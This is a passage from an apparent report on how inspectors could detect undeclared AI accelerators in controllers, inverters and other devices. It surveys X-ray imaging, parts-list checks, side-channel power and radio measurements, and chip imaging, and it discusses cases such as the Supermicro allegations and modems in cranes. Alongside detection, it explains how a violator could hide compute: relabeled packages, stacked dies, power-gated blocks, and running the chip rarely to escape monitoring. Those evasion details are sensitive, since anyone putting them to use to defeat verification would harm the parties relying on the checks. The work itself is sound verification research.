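X-rays pass easily through plastic and fairly easily through silicon, while copper and solder absorb more of them. In an X-ray image of a circuit board, the dies are therefore faint, but the copper tracks, solder joints and fine wires inside the packages stand out. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, which lets an inspector look at one layer of the board at a time. *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* (Botero, Wilson et al.) reports that CT can image an entire circuit board without taking its layers apart.

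A large accelerator would be easy to spot in such an image. An H100-class chip sits in a package several centimetres across with thousands of solder contacts, and a ring of coils and capacitors around it supplies hundreds of amps at about one volt. An inspector could recognize this pattern without knowing what the device should look like. A Myriad X would be harder to recognize because its package is less than a centimetre wide and looks much like dozens of others.

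To find a small addition, the inspector has to compare the image with one of a reference unit. If the inspected party supplies that unit, it could put the hidden chip there too. Botero and colleagues accept a board as a golden reference if a trusted facility made it from a trusted design, or if someone has verified it by complete reverse engineering. An inspector of foreign equipment can use only a board verified by reverse engineering.

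An inspector could choose one controller at random, take it apart completely, and then X-ray the others and look for differences. He would find the accelerator in the dismantled unit if every controller contained one, but would have to rely on the X-rays if only a few did. He wouldn't need to trust the inspected party, provided that he chose the first unit himself. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) investigates whether inspectors could compare electrical measurements with a simulation instead of a genuine board, which would still require trustworthy design files.

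Much of the research on malicious changes to circuit boards concerns alterations too small for this kind of comparison to detect. Botero and colleagues describe attackers changing the width or spacing of tracks in a board's inner layers, which can cause unwanted behaviour without adding any parts. They think inspectors could find such changes only by reconstructing the whole board. An inspector looking for AI compute can ignore most of these changes and look for chip packages instead, because copper tracks alone cannot multiply matrices.

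Finding packages is easy on a flat circuit board but harder in a real product. Large metal parts cast shadows and cause streaks in CT images, and an inverter is full of coils, copper bars and thick aluminium. A car doesn't fit in a laboratory scanner. Customs scanners can take a whole truck, but their images are too coarse to identify a small chip. They are better suited to finding smuggled H100 boards, which have heavy heat sinks.

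### Opening the case and matching the parts list

With the case open, the inspector removes the heat sinks and metal shields, photographs both sides of each board and lists every chip. He compares this list with the manufacturer's bill of materials, which shows every part in the product and the quantity of each. He notes any chip missing from the bill, then has to confirm that each of the others is the part listed there. To do this, he reads the chip's markings, finds the chip maker's data sheet and checks the package size and contact layout against it.

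Memory is one of the best clues to an accelerator. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up at least 3.5 gigabytes, and most industrial controllers need far less than that. If the memory chips on a board add up to 512 megabytes, the board can't hold the model, however fast its processor is. Several fast memory chips around one chip would be suspicious on a board that only switches pumps on and off. So would voltage regulators that can supply much more current than the declared processor uses.

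The size of the die also limits how much computing a chip can do. The H100 performs about 2.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each square millimetre of its 814-square-millimetre die. At that density, a 50-square-millimetre die could provide about 0.06 H100-equivalents. This is only a rough guide, because a designer could devote more of the die to arithmetic, and an older manufacturing process would fit less into the same area. The inspector can often estimate the die's size from an X-ray of its contacts, or can destroy one chip to measure the die.

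The markings on a package are much weaker evidence. Counterfeiters routinely sand off the original text and print a new part number. *FPIC* (2022), which presents a set of circuit-board images for training inspection software, defines counterfeits to include parts whose function or performance is misrepresented. A violator could print an ordinary processor's part number on an accelerator. The relabeled accelerator would still need a package of the right size, and the board's tracks would have to lead to the contacts it uses. An inspector who traces the connections to memory and power may notice that they don't match the data sheet for the printed part number.

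A violator can also stack an extra die inside a legitimate package. Manufacturers do this openly to save space. Intel, for example, sold one version of the Myriad X with 512 megabytes of memory in the same package. On a board, that version looks like one small chip, without the separate memory that is the best visual clue.

Making such a package secretly is affordable. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) cites estimates by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang that an implant connected by fine wires would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars, and one in a chip-sized package hundreds of thousands. Even if an implant cost $500,000 to develop, spreading that over 5,000 controllers would add only $100 to each. The wired version is easier to find because the extra wires show up in an X-ray. Stacked dies joined by tiny vertical connections may require closer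 imaging of the chip itself.

An inspector may miss an accelerator built into a chip with many functions, even if the chip is not disguised. In 2024 STMicroelectronics introduced the STM32N6, a microcontroller (a small processor for controlling equipment) with an NPU that can do 0.6 trillion operations per second. It was the first microcontroller in the company's STM32 family, which is common in industrial products, to have an NPU. An inspector could confirm that every chip on the board was listed on an accurate bill of materials and still not realize that the STM32N6 contained an accelerator unless he read its data sheet. Many companies design chips for their own products and publish no data sheet, so the inspector has to rely on tests of what the chip can do or images of its die.

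### Automated inspection and its false alarms

Nobody could check the 200,000 packages in the controller shipment by eye. Electronics factories already use machines that photograph each finished board and compare it with a picture of a good one. Factories do this to catch missing parts and bad solder joints, but the same comparison can reveal an extra chip. *FPIC* also describes proposals for software that would identify the parts in a photograph and write the bill of materials, which would help an inspector who has no picture of a good board.

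Error rates for this software mostly come from tests on manufacturing faults. *Online PCB Defect Detector on a New PCB Defect Dataset* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network on pairs of images of the same bare board, one without faults and one with faults in the copper, such as breaks and short circuits. The network scored 98.6% on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. This is encouraging for ordinary faults, but the boards carried no chips, and nobody was trying to fool the software. A violator who can buy the same software can keep changing the disguise until the board passes.

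False alarms also add up because each device has so many parts. If software wrongly flags one package in a hundred and each board has forty packages, it would flag at least one package on about a third of the honest controllers. At one in a thousand, it would still flag about 4% of the honest controllers, or nearly 200 in the shipment, and an engineer would have to investigate each one.

Some of these alarms would come from real changes to the board that are not violations. Manufacturers replace parts with equivalents from other suppliers when stocks run out, and they do not always update the bill of materials. The inspector can reduce these false alarms by asking in advance for a list of approved substitutes, and by setting the software to ignore small parts such as resistors and concentrate on packages large enough to hold a useful die.

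*The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reviews imaging methods and algorithms for finding implants on boards and lists unsolved problems. The title refers to the best-known case of an alleged hidden chip, which also prompted stronger claims about what inspection could do. The University of Florida (2018) quoted Mark Tehranipoor, director of its hardware security institute, as saying his team's system of optical scans, microscopy and X-rays could have found the chip "in a matter of seconds to minutes". This claim can't be checked because nobody has publicly produced the chip.

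### Searches for undeclared parts

#### Supermicro's server boards

Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had added spy chips the size of a grain of rice to server boards made by the American company Supermicro. The magazine said Amazon found the chips while considering buying another company, and Apple found one too. According to Data Center Dynamics, Amazon and Apple denied this, and the US Department of Homeland Security disputed it.

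Supermicro hired the investigations firm Nardello & Co to test a sample of its boards. The sample included the type of board pictured in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies named in the article, and newer boards. In a letter to customers, Supermicro (2018) reported that the firm had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". Supermicro did not publish the firm's methods or the number of boards tested, and it had an interest in the result.

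Bloomberg expanded its allegations in 2021, reporting that the Pentagon had found thousands of servers sending data to China in 2010 because of hidden chips. One security executive told Bloomberg that the chip he had heard about "was architected onto the final device", rather than soldered on by someone with brief access to the board. If he was right, a factory that compared each board with its own design files might have passed them all. Supermicro lists this comparison among its safeguards.

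Supermicro also denied the new allegations. In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) criticized the reliance on anonymous and second-hand sources and asked why no spy chip had turned up in public. Bloomberg has never retracted the story. In *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) wrote that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in the wild. Without a confirmed case, researchers have to test their methods on implants they make themselves. In *Stealth Attacks on PCBs*, Kabin, Schaeffner and colleagues (2024) altered circuit boards and took optical and X-ray pictures to see how visible the changes were. Their devices did not function, so the pictures are evidence only about how well a part can be hidden.

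#### Modems on port cranes

In 2024 a US House of Representatives inquiry found cellular modems on Chinese-made cranes at American ports. The dispute was about why the modems were there, not whether they existed. The Washington Examiner's *House investigation finds Chinese-made cranes at US ports have communications gear installed* reported that nobody had requested or documented the modems, but that modems are not unusual on cranes. Officials at one port already knew about theirs.

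Inspectors under an AI agreement would face similar disputes if the rules depended on the owner's purpose. A crane manufacturer could say that an accelerator helps the crane recognize containers, and this might well be true. A rule that requires owners to declare every accelerator above a threshold avoids these disputes, because inspectors only have to show that the device contains one the owner didn't declare.

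#### Radios in solar inverters

The May 2025 Reuters report about undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made inverters was based on teardowns. The Watch, a US military magazine that reprinted the report, described experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to look for security problems. One of the report's sources said some batteries also contained undocumented cellular radios.

A later report came from Denmark, where a routine inspection found unexplained components on circuit boards for the energy supply network. The trade association Green Power Denmark told Reuters that it did not know how critical the components were or whether anyone had bad intentions, and later confirmed to pv magazine that they were unrelated to solar inverters. In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration warned that undocumented radios had been found in some foreign-made inverters and battery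 systems, according to the Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *US Warns Hidden Radios May Be Embedded In Solar-Powered Highway Infrastructure*. Late that year, a critic pointed out to pv magazine that nobody had published a well-documented teardown of an inverter containing an illicit device.

The US Department of Energy then gave energy companies an analysis dated 20 January 2026, which it has not published. Groom, who saw the analysis for Reuters, reported that the department had inspected about 30 inverters and found two that differed from their documentation. It judged both differences to be "non-malicious and non-intentional". The original report had not included the number of devices inspected. Even if the 30 were a random sample, finding no malicious devices among them would be consistent with almost one in ten inverters being malicious.

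The two discrepancies may be more relevant to AI agreements than the absence of malicious devices. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) explains that the documents supplied with an inverter often list only the communication features that someone has activated. A manufacturer could similarly omit an NPU that its software doesn't use. An agreement would therefore have to require declarations of everything a chip contains, including parts that are switched off. If 2 in 30 is typical of honest paperwork, an inspector would find innocent discrepancies in about 330 of the 5,000 controllers.

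In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission restricted foreign inverters anyway, barring new models made abroad from receiving the authorization they need for sale unless they obtain an exemption. The FCC (2026) quotes two reasons, dependence on foreign supply and the risk that manufacturers could switch inverters off through their ordinary remote connections. Neither depends on a hidden part, so a teardown could not have removed these concerns. In August the agency reduced the range of inverters covered, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026) reported.

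#### Remote access to buses

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses in 2025, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers drove the buses inside a mountain to block outside signals, which made it easier to tell what the buses were transmitting.

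Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus had a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, through which the manufacturer could reach the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could use this access to stop the bus. The cameras were not connected to the internet, which ruled out one of the two risks Ruter set out to investigate. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely.

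Yutong disputes the conclusion about control, saying that remote updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). But a British investigation agreed with Ruter in January 2026 that someone could technically disable the buses remotely, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

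The disagreement is about what a known connection allows, which a list of the bus's parts would not settle. Ruter had to examine the software and the systems the modem could reach. An inspector would have the same difficulty with a chip declared as less capable than it is.

Results from one country may not apply in another, either. According to a letter to a British parliamentary committee, summarized by Beyond the Vote (2026), workshops install the software updates on Yutong buses in the UK, and nobody installs them remotely. If that is correct, an inspector who examined only British buses would have missed the remote updates that Ruter found in Norway.

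## Measuring a device while it runs: side-channel analysis

An inspector can match every chip in a controller to an accurate parts list and still miss an extra die inside a package, or an NPU that no data sheet mentions. When that hardware computes, it draws current, and the current produces heat and magnetic fields that the inspector can measure without opening the chip. In the late 1990s cryptographers showed that such side channels can reveal the secret keys a chip is using. Researchers later used the same kinds of measurements to look for hardware trojans, which are circuits that should not be in the chip.

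### How the comparison works

The inspector starts by giving the device a fixed set of inputs, because its power draw depends on what it is doing. For a controller, these could be ten seconds of recorded sensor readings. While the controller responds, the inspector records a trace, a series of measurements over time. A current probe on the supply line records power. A small coil held over a chip picks up rapidly changing electromagnetic fields, and a magnetometer picks up magnetic fields that change more slowly. The inspector can also time the outputs, since extra circuitry attached to a wire slightly delays the signals on that wire.

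The inspector repeats the run many times and averages the traces to reduce random noise. He then subtracts the average trace of a golden reference that received the same inputs. The residue contains any contribution from hidden hardware, but also the remaining noise and the differences that exist between any two devices without hidden hardware. Those differences come largely from process variation. No two dies have transistors of exactly the same size, so some dies draw more current than others. *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection* calls process variation the "main enemy" of the method.

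The inspector therefore tests whether the residue is larger than noise and variation would normally produce. For power, a simple version of the test is:

z = ΔP / √(σ_v² + σ_m² / N)

Here ΔP is the extra power that the hidden hardware draws, σ_v is the standard deviation between honest devices, σ_m is the random error of one measurement, and N is the number of runs averaged. The result, z, is the size of the hidden signal in standard deviations.

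Suppose honest controllers draw 8 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 watts between units, and one measurement has an error of 0.2 watts. Averaged over 100 runs, a controller with a hidden Myriad X running at 2 watts would then measure about 5 standard deviations above the reference. If the inspector flags every controller that measures more than 3 standard deviations above it, he will catch about 98% of those with a running Myriad X and wrongly flag about 7 of 5,000 honest ones. Averaging 10,000 runs would barely help, because it would almost eliminate the measurement error but not the differences between units.

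This test also gives the inspector a tighter limit on undeclared compute than the power supply's rating does. An accelerator that adds 1.2 watts would go undetected half the time. At 10 trillion operations per joule, it could do 12 trillion operations per second, or 0.006 H100-equivalents. 5,000 of them would total about 30 H100-equivalents, compared with the 630 allowed by the power rating alone.

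The test works much less well on a device that handles a lot of power. If 5-kilowatt solar inverters differ from each other by 0.5% in efficiency, that 25-watt difference at full output would hide a 2-watt chip. An inspector would do better to measure the supply line to the inverter's control board, where the declared components draw only a few watts.

### From chip fingerprints to magnetic images

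The inspector still needs a reference he can trust. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) proposed a way for chip buyers to make one. The buyer measures a few chips from a batch, takes them apart to confirm that they are genuine, and combines their traces into a fingerprint of the batch. Statistical tests then show which of the remaining chips don't match. The same procedure would work for controllers, as long as the inspector measures the sample units before he dismantles them.

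Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on simulated circuits for RSA encryption, adding trojans that took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the main circuit's area. The trojans drew too little power for a simple comparison to reveal them. The team therefore separated the traces mathematically into independent patterns and looked for the trojan in patterns where genuine chips hardly differ, which reduces σ_v in the formula. They reported that they could detect trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit.

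These results came from simulations of power draw, not measurements of real chips. The team also warned that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to design the chips differently, and a modern phone chip has more than 10 billion transistors.

An NPU is a much larger target than the trojans in the 2007 experiment. It takes up about 2% of the die on Apple's A11 phone chip from 2017 and about 7% on the A12 from 2018. Relative to the chip, that is 200 to 700 times the size of the smallest trojan. But if every chip of a model contains the NPU, the reference chip does too, and subtracting one trace from the other removes the NPU's signal. The comparison can therefore help find an accelerator that was added to some units, but it can't reveal that a declaration understates the compute of a chip that is the same in every unit.

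*Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, by Jain, Zhou and Guin, describes a way to reduce the effect of process variation. Researchers divide the chip into segments, so that a hidden circuit accounts for a larger share of the measured power, and compare segments of the same chip that should draw equal power. The comparison works because neighbouring parts of a die tend to vary together. However, an inspector needs design information and test functions to choose the segments and activate them separately, and the manufacturer may not provide them.

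#### Imaging currents with a diamond

A magnetic image can also separate the parts of a chip without its designer's help. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) placed a thin diamond, 4 millimetres square, on a chip. The diamond contained tiny defects that glow red under green laser light. Microwaves at certain frequencies dim the glow, and a magnetic field shifts those frequencies, so a camera can map the field across the chip. The map has pixels about 6 thousandths of a millimetre wide and shows which power lines carry more current than others.

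The chip was an FPGA, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The team removed the top of its package, loaded versions of an encryption circuit with and without a trojan, and took 80 images of each. A neural network reduced each image to a few numbers, and another program grouped the images without labels showing which ones came from a circuit with a trojan. On average, this method classified 87% of the images correctly. Most of the others were too noisy to assign to a group.

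The smallest trojan had a trigger only 0.5% as large as the encryption circuit. The trigger was outside the camera's view, but the team still detected the trojan because it changed the currents and wiring in the part the camera could see. The 87% average excludes this case. The method did worse on a set of simpler circuits with trojans of various sizes, where it misclassified or could not assign 23% of the images.

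An inspector could use the method without a golden reference by imaging many chips, letting the software group them, and dismantling one from each group. This would reveal a few modified chips in a large batch. If every chip had the same hidden circuit, they would form one group, and the dismantled chip would contain the circuit. However, Ashok and colleagues reconfigured a single FPGA for their tests, so they did not have to distinguish a trojan from the differences between two physical chips. They left that problem for later work. Each image takes one to five minutes, so 80 images would take between one and seven hours per chip.

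#### Testing without inside knowledge

In a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, Pintur (2025) examined what a tester can do without knowing a chip's internal design. The first method was to feed random inputs to circuits on FPGAs and monitor their power draw for anomalies. An active trojan changed the power draw enough to be detected, but random inputs were an impractical way to activate one because they almost never included the pattern that triggers it.

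The second method could detect a trojan that had not activated. It used ring oscillators, small loops of logic that switch back and forth at a speed that depends on the local supply voltage. Nearby circuits draw current and lower that voltage slightly, so a network of oscillators can reveal extra circuitry. On chips made with a 28-nanometre process, Pintur's statistical test classified every device correctly, despite the variation between chips. However, the oscillators have to be inside the chip, and the test needs reference devices. An inspector could use the method on foreign equipment only if the manufacturer had built in oscillators that the inspector trusted.

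### Measuring whole devices from outside

Useful AI work draws far more power than a trojan's trigger, so an inspector may be able to detect it with much simpler equipment. In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) built a detector for about $40, using a $3 magnetic sensor, to find malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on a computer's graphics chip (GPU). The sensor sits on the outside of the case and measures the magnetic field from the cables that power the GPU.

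Mining gives a GPU's current a distinctive rhythm because the GPU repeats the same calculation in large batches. An Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti works on about 22,400 calculations at a time and completes about 33 million per second, so its current peaks about 1,470 times a second. The team used each GPU model's specifications to estimate the likely range of this frequency. In tests on 14 models, one-second recordings were enough to detect mining 98.6% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 0.7% on every model.

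The other programs in the test were not easy to tell apart from mining by power alone, since 36 of the 80 kept the GPU more than 99% busy. Thirteen of the 80 were AI training tasks, which Xiao and colleagues counted as harmless. An inspector looking for AI training would need to find a signature that it has and other heavy work lacks, and would also need to know which chip was being measured. When the team trained the detector on one GPU model and tested it on the 13 others, it caught 83% of the mining on average, but only 49% on the worst one. It also missed more than half of the mining when demanding graphics programs ran at the same time.

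#### Recognizing neural networks

Other researchers have gone further and identified which kind of neural network a GPU is running. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2022) did this with a magnetic sensor placed within millimetres of the GPU's power cable. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, 2026) increased the range to 6 metres with ModelSpy, a system whose radio receiver fits in a backpack.

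ModelSpy picks up radio waves that a GPU's memory and voltage regulators emit whenever they are on. Each layer of a neural network reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which changes the strength of these waves. Software trained on examples uses these changes to work out the sequence of layers. Across five consumer GPUs, it identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy. A concrete wall made little difference. Accuracy was about 87% at 5 metres but fell to 42% at 7 metres. It averaged only about 70% when the software was trained on one generation of GPU and tested on another.

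All 141,000 trials in this study ran a neural network, so they show how well ModelSpy can describe a network that is known to be running. They do not show how often it would mistake a video game or a physics simulation for a neural network, which an inspector would need to know before accusing anyone.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used an antenna up to a metre away to record the signal from an RTX 4090 graphics card while it ran a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. Each token the model generated produced a separate burst in the signal, so anyone with the recording could count the tokens. Because memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate tokens, an inspector who knows the bandwidth and the token rate could calculate the largest model the chip could be running. For example, if a device with a bandwidth of 77 gigabytes per second produces 22 tokens per second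 for one user, the parameters it reads for each token take up at most 3.5 gigabytes.

Reading the parameters themselves was much harder. The team needed 2 million recordings, taken from a metre away through glass, to find a single parameter, and assumed that it already knew the seven others in the same calculation. Horvath and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept and say that exploiting it is not yet practical. They note that metal shielding would stop the signal at a distance. Many industrial controllers and inverters have metal cases, so an inspector would often have to open the case and hold the antenna close to the board.

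#### Smaller and hidden devices

GPUs are also easier to detect than the small accelerators that would fit in a controller. At a distance r from a long wire carrying a current I, the magnetic field is

B = μ₀I / 2πr

where μ₀ is a constant. A GPU can draw 30 amps, which produces a field of 60 microtesla at 10 centimetres, about as strong as the Earth's. A 2.5-watt chip on a 12-volt supply adds only 0.2 amps and 0.4 microtesla. The return wire usually runs close by and cancels much of even that.

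Researchers have nevertheless detected small devices at short range. *GPSBuster* (Li, Yan and colleagues) used a portable radio receiver to find hidden GPS trackers. A tracker's chip emits weak peaks at a recognizable set of frequencies while it processes satellite signals. By adding up these peaks, *GPSBuster* detected ten best-selling models with an overall success rate of 98.4%. *Eye of Sauron* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) used emissions from memory to find hidden cameras, including those with no network connection. Both methods detect emissions from a task that the device has to perform. For a small AI accelerator, that task would be reading parameters from memory.

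A non-linear junction detector finds electronics even when they are not running. It sends out a radio signal and picks up the characteristic response of the junctions in transistors and diodes. Silicon Chip, an electronics magazine, describes how security teams used these detectors to find bugs in walls, even bugs without power. The detector can't distinguish an AI chip from a radio, and an industrial controller already contains many junctions, so it would be more useful for finding computers hidden in a wall or in a shipment of furniture.

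| Study or source | What the method detects | Greatest distance | Does the target have to be running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues | Extra circuits on a chip | Diamond touching the opened chip | Yes |
| Maia and colleagues | Neural network on a GPU | Millimetres from the power cable | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues (MagTracer) | Cryptocurrency mining on a GPU | 24 cm through metal, 28 cm through plastic | Yes |
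| Li and colleagues | GPS tracker | 61 cm | Yes |
| Horvath and colleagues | Language model on a GPU | 1 m | Yes |
| Tech Briefs' *Remote Detection of Electronic Devices* | Any electronics, by junction detector | About 2 m, more often 15–30 cm | No |
| Xiao and colleagues (ModelSpy) | Neural network on a GPU | 6 m | Yes |

Of these, only the diamond microscope is clearly a laboratory instrument. Inspectors could carry the others to a warehouse, but to use the GPU methods they would first need recordings from the same or a similar chip.

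### Hardware that is switched off

When a block on a chip is idle but still has power, a small leakage current flows through its transistors. To save energy, designers often cut power to idle blocks, a technique called power gating, which nearly stops the leakage. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, designed a trojan that used power gating and showed that advanced side-channel fingerprinting could miss it while it was dormant.

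In the controller example, a switched-off accelerator that leaked 20 milliwatts would have a z of 0.05 instead of 5, so the inspector would flag it barely more often than an honest unit. An accelerator can be inactive without any intention to deceive. The one in the Siemens module, for example, is idle without its SD card.

An idle AI accelerator is harder to detect than a dormant trojan, because no part of it has to be running. In the diamond experiment, the team could detect trojans that had not delivered their payloads, but the triggers were always running, because a trigger has to watch for its signal. An accelerator doesn't need a trigger, since ordinary software on the main processor can switch it on. Some optical methods can locate idle circuits, but they need access to the die.

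#### Forcing the hardware to work

The inspector can try to make an accelerator run by using every function the device has. He can show faces to a camera, play speech to a device with a microphone, or fly a drone past obstacles. If an advertised function relies on an undeclared accelerator, the accelerator will draw more power when the function starts. If the device has a slot or a port for AI software, as the Siemens module does, the inspector can also load his own neural network.

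None of this will start an accelerator that responds only to its owner's private software. Searching for the right command has the same weakness as Pintur's random inputs, which could confirm that a trojan was active but rarely activated one. The inspector would have a better chance if he could examine the device's software to see which hardware it can control.

#### Monitoring for longer

Hidden compute is useful to its owner only when it runs. Jin and Sullivan therefore propose evaluating chips while they are in use, instead of testing them only once, after manufacture. For an AI agreement, this could mean attaching a sealed power meter to some of the controllers in the factory where they are used.

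If an accelerator runs 10% of the time, an inspector who measures during 29 randomly chosen hours has a 95% chance of observing it running at least once. If it runs 1% of the time, the inspector needs about 300 hours. The owner can lower the chance of detection by using the accelerator less, but then gets less computing from it. This trade-off matters for training, which takes months of continuous work, but much less for a drone that needs its hidden ability once.

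The calculation also assumes that the owner doesn't know when the inspector is measuring. In a laboratory, a device is away from its normal network and workload, so the accelerator may never start. On the owner's premises, the meter could reveal when a factory is busy and what it is making, so the owner might object.

Long monitoring also produces more false alarms. MagTracer's average false alarm rate was 0.31% per one-second recording. An inspector who treated every second as a separate test would get about 11 false alarms an hour from each device busy with other work. To avoid these, the inspector would have to require a signal that lasted for minutes, and would then miss shorter bursts of activity.

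#### Measuring the supply network

A device's supply network consists of the copper and capacitors that carry power to its chips. An accelerator draws current in sudden bursts, so it usually needs its own capacitors nearby. The inspector can send a weak alternating signal into the network at many frequencies and measure the impedance, which is how strongly the network resists the signal. Added capacitors or chips change the impedance, even if the accelerator is idle or off during the test.

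*Parasitic Circus* used this kind of measurement in trying to replace a genuine reference board with a simulation, and found that unintended electrical properties of the components strongly affected how well the simulation matched the measurements. Ordinary capacitors also commonly differ from their rated values by 10% or 20%, which has the same effect as process variation in a chip. The method is therefore more promising for detecting a large added accelerator, with dozens of capacitors around it, than a Myriad X.

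### Devices that are allowed to run AI

Many devices have a declared NPU and use it every day. A security camera, for example, might be allowed to detect people but not to identify them. Both tasks run an image-recognition network on the same NPU, so the camera's power draw could be similar for both.

ModelSpy might distinguish the two networks if their layers differed. If only their parameters differed, it would reconstruct the same design for both. What a network recognizes depends on its parameters, which Horvath and colleagues could recover only one at a time and with a great deal of prior knowledge. An inspector who needs to know a network's purpose would learn more from examining the software than from measuring emissions.

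The inspector's task is easier because the controllers are declared to have no AI hardware, but signs of a neural network would still not prove that declaration false. Ordinary processors can run small networks, though more slowly, and a factory might use such a network to predict when a pump will fail. The inspector would have to show that the controller was doing more AI work than its declared processor could do.

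Pooled devices are even harder to detect this way, because a phone's emissions don't reveal whose computation it is running. Many phones legitimately use their NPUs at night, for example to sort photographs while they charge. Phones training a model together might show a shared pattern. The 57 phones in the earlier example would all compute for about 42 minutes and then exchange data for 9. To notice this, an inspector would have to measure many privately owned phones at once. The exchanges would be easier to spot in records of the phones' network traffic. Phones that each ran their own copy of a finished model would show no shared pattern, because each would be processing separate requests.

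## Imaging the inside of chips

Electrical measurements can miss an accelerator if it is switched off or if every unit contains one. An image of the die can reveal it in either case, because its circuits take up the same area on the chip whether or not they are running.

A die has its transistors on the front, beneath ten or more layers of metal wiring. The transistors and wiring together are about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick, and everything behind them is plain silicon. Chip makers name their manufacturing processes after a length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A smaller number means smaller transistors, though it no longer matches the size of any particular part. Many industrial chips use processes of 28 nanometres or more, while recent phone and AI chips use 5 nanometres or less.

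The more detail an inspector wants, the longer the imaging takes and the more likely it is to destroy the chip. Most published research is about detecting changes to a few logic gates, which requires very detailed images. Finding an accelerator may require much less detail.

### Infrared photographs

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to near-infrared light, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuits through the silicon on its back. This is easiest with a flip-chip package, in which the die lies face down with its back either bare or under a metal lid. Most fast processors come in such packages. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) examined three chips this way without thinning or polishing the silicon. One of the chips had a lid, which they pried off with a knife after cooling the chip in a household freezer.

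The wavelength of the light limits the detail. A microscope can separate two points if the distance between them is at least about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Krachenfels and colleagues used a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres and a lens with an aperture of 0.71, which gives a limit of about 0.9 micrometres. An advanced chip has around 100 transistors in each square micrometre, so the photograph shows the outlines and textures of blocks but not single transistors.

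A motorized microscope could probably image a die of 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor, in about an hour. Imaging does not destroy the chip and may not require removing it from the device. In 2023, Andrew Huang, the engineer who estimated the cost of chip implants, published a method for inspecting silicon in infrared while the chip is still in place.

Not every chip allows this. In cheaper packages, the die often sits face up on a metal frame, encased in plastic. To reach the back, an inspector would have to mill through the frame, which can ruin the chip. In many phones, a memory package sits on top of the processor and blocks the view. A violator could also hide one die behind another, or coat the back with metal, although the coating would be suspicious.

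### Laser images of idle circuits

An infrared photograph shows where the circuits are but not their state. Krachenfels and colleagues also read the state of idle circuits, using a technique that chip makers developed to find faults. They stopped the chip's clock so that nothing was switching, then made the supply voltage rise and fall slightly about 80,000 times a second. This ripple changes how much laser light each transistor reflects, and a transistor that is on responds differently from one that is off. A laser microscope scanned the back of the die and recorded the part of the reflection that varied in step with the ripple.

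The three chips were reconfigurable FPGAs, made with 28- and 20-nanometre processes. The team imaged the original configuration, changed it, took another image and subtracted the first from the second. The difference revealed changes as small as a few bits in one of the tables that define the chip's logic. It also revealed two trojans from a standard test collection. The trojans did not have to be active to be detected, and one of them added only six logic gates.

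An FPGA can serve as a neural-network accelerator, and its physical structure looks the same whatever its configuration, so only an image of its state would show a change in configuration. The inspector would need a reference image from a chip with a trusted configuration, taken with the clock stopped at the same point. Without one, the inspector could still count the multipliers built into the FPGA and treat them all as available for AI.

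Laser imaging is slower than photography. The laser rested on each point for 2 to 5 milliseconds. At one point per square micrometre, a die of 100 square millimetres would take at least 58 hours, and the team spaced its points more closely than that. The method also requires changes to the circuit board. The team removed the larger capacitors that smooth the supply voltage and, on two of the three boards, replaced the voltage regulator. The chip survives, but someone has to repair the board before the device can be used again.

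None of the experiments involved a block whose power had been cut. The voltage ripple might not reach the transistors in such a block, and the block would then appear dark in the laser image. It would still show up in an infrared photograph, so an inspector could compare the two images and look for large areas of circuitry that never respond to the ripple.

### Taking the chip apart

A laboratory normally has to destroy a chip to see its individual transistors and wires. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware, describes the usual steps. Technicians dissolve the plastic package in acid, then remove the die's layers one at a time by polishing, chemical etching or bombardment with ions. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can resolve details of a few nanometres but images only the surface. Software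 joins the pictures of each layer, aligns the layers, and traces the wires and transistors to produce a netlist, a list of every logic gate and its connections.

A technician who polishes a little too far destroys the layer underneath, so the laboratory usually needs several copies of the chip. It also needs expensive microscopes, experienced operators and, for advanced chips, a clean room.

#### A test with planted changes

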